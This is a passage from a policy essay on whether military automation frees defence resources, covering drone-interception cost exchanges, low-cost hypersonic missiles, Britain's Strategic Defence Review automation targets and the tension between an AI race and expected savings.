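Automation might also free resources by letting militaries use cheap weapons in place of expensive ones. Planners use the term "cost exchange" for the comparison between the cost of an attack and the cost of stopping it. An official told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon wanted to learn from Ukraine's use of drones against other drones "at cost and scale".

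Suppose an enemy launches 100 attack drones that cost $35,000 each, or $3.5 million in total. The defender has interceptor missiles that cost $4 million each and hit 95 per cent of the time, and small interceptor drones that cost $15,000 each and hit 70 per cent of the time. These are round numbers, but the prices of the attack drone and the missile are close to common estimates for Iran's Shahed and the newest Patriot interceptor. If the defender sends two interceptor drones at the same target, both miss 9 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.3).

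| Defence | Cost | Attack drones that get through |
|---|---|---|
| One missile at each attack drone | $400 million | 5 |
| Two interceptor drones at each attack drone | $3 million | 9 |
| Two interceptor drones at each, then a missile at each survivor | $39 million | Fewer than 1 |

A defender using only missiles spends $114 for every dollar the attacker spends, and could run out of missiles long before the attacker runs out of drones. Using only interceptor drones, it spends less than the attacker, but nine attack drones get through. Firing missiles at those nine costs another $36 million and stops between eight and nine of them, or about $4.2 million for each one stopped. That is worth paying to protect a radar but not an empty warehouse, so the best choice depends on what the attack drones would hit.

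The table makes the cheap interceptors look better than they are, because it assumes that their misses are unrelated, and fog or jamming could make most of them miss on the same night. They also have a short range, so a large base needs several launch sites, each with a crew on duty at all hours. AI helps with both problems, because an interceptor that steers itself over the last stretch is harder to jam and takes less skill to operate.

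Still, this is one of the strongest arguments for military automation, because the mixed defence would be far cheaper than missiles alone even if prices or hit rates changed considerably.

It is less certain that using small drones in place of interceptor missiles frees money for other capabilities. The Pentagon saves money only if it had budgeted for the missiles and then buys fewer of them. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft for 2027 instead includes $32 billion for additional interceptors, and MeriTalk reports that the same bill has $2 billion for the task force that counters small drones. The committee attributed the need to low munitions stocks, which American operations in 2026 had exposed. Many of the interceptors are also meant to stop ballistic missiles, which small drones cannot do.

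Offensive weapons raise the same question. In May, Michael told senators that the start-up Castelion is developing a hypersonic missile (one that flies at more than five times the speed of sound) that would cost less than $500,000, compared with the $50 million "we pay today", according to The Cipher Brief. The Pentagon wants permission and money to buy more than 12,000 over five years. At $500,000 each, they would cost about $6 billion, the price of 120 missiles at $50 million each. If the Pentagon would otherwise have bought those 120, it would get a hundred times as many missiles for the same money and have nothing left over for ships or training.

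Michael's ratio is also a forecast. The Navy expects an early version of the missile in 2027, and the Pentagon will sign the large contract only after testing. A cheaper missile may have a shorter range or a smaller warhead, in which case commanders will still want some of the expensive ones. A low price also comes more from simple design and mass production than from automation.

### Britain's targets

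Britain has linked automation to defence resources more explicitly than the United States has. Its Strategic Defence Review, written by three outsiders and published by the government in June 2025, relied on such savings to help pay for its priorities. It recommended automating at least 20 per cent of the defence ministry's personnel, finance and commercial work by July 2028, partly to free service members from desk jobs. It also recommended cutting the ministry's civil service costs by at least 10 per cent by 2030. The government accepted all the recommendations.

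These targets have numbers and dates, but they don't rule out the problems that GAO found in Washington. A ministry could automate a fifth of its transactions and keep all its staff if the remaining transactions were the difficult ones. It could also meet the cost target by freezing recruitment, as the Pentagon did, without automating anything. To show that automation had freed the money, it would have to meet both targets in the same offices.

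Both deadlines are still ahead, so it is too early to judge the British approach, but the early signs are not encouraging. The government promised to set out what it would buy, and how it would pay, in a Defence Investment Plan in autumn 2025, but missed that date. The trial of Copilot at the Department for Business and Trade, which involved the same sort of office work that the review proposed automating, found no robust evidence of higher productivity.

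### Spending more now or less later

Officials who believe in an AI race want to spend more now, while those who believe military automation saves money expect to spend less later. These aims can be compatible, since a factory that buys machines also spends first and saves afterwards. But racing increases the initial spending and shortens the period of savings.

Suppose a piece of software costs $100 million and saves $25 million a year, so it pays for itself in four years. If the Pentagon pays 30 per cent more to have it sooner and replaces it after three years to keep up with China, it spends $130 million to save $75 million. Hegseth's order to field new models within 30 days of their release makes such losses more likely. But a new model sometimes does the old one's work for less money, and an office that can swap models without rebuilding the software around them would benefit.

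Hegseth expects the race to last for the foreseeable future, so he also has no planned point at which to stop racing and collect the savings. Meanwhile, other defence needs already compete for any money AI frees. The White House (2026) asked for $445 billion more for defence in 2027 than in 2026, and The Legal 500 lists a separate $67 billion request to pay for operations against Iran. If every hour saved on GenAI.mil became cash, a year's savings would cover about a tenth of the Iran request.

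Officials also have a reason to emphasise the race with China more than the savings from AI. A defence secretary who reports that AI has saved $6 billion risks having the budget cut by that amount. Hegseth's order to his staff is consistent with this incentive, since it asked them to measure how fast AI spreads but not how much it saves.

The Pentagon could avoid the conflict by applying the two claims to different projects. It could judge targeting software and interceptor drones by how they perform in combat, and stop promising that they will pay for something else. It could judge office software by the money it saves, recording what the work cost before, setting a date by which the tool should have paid for itself, and naming the programme that will receive the savings.
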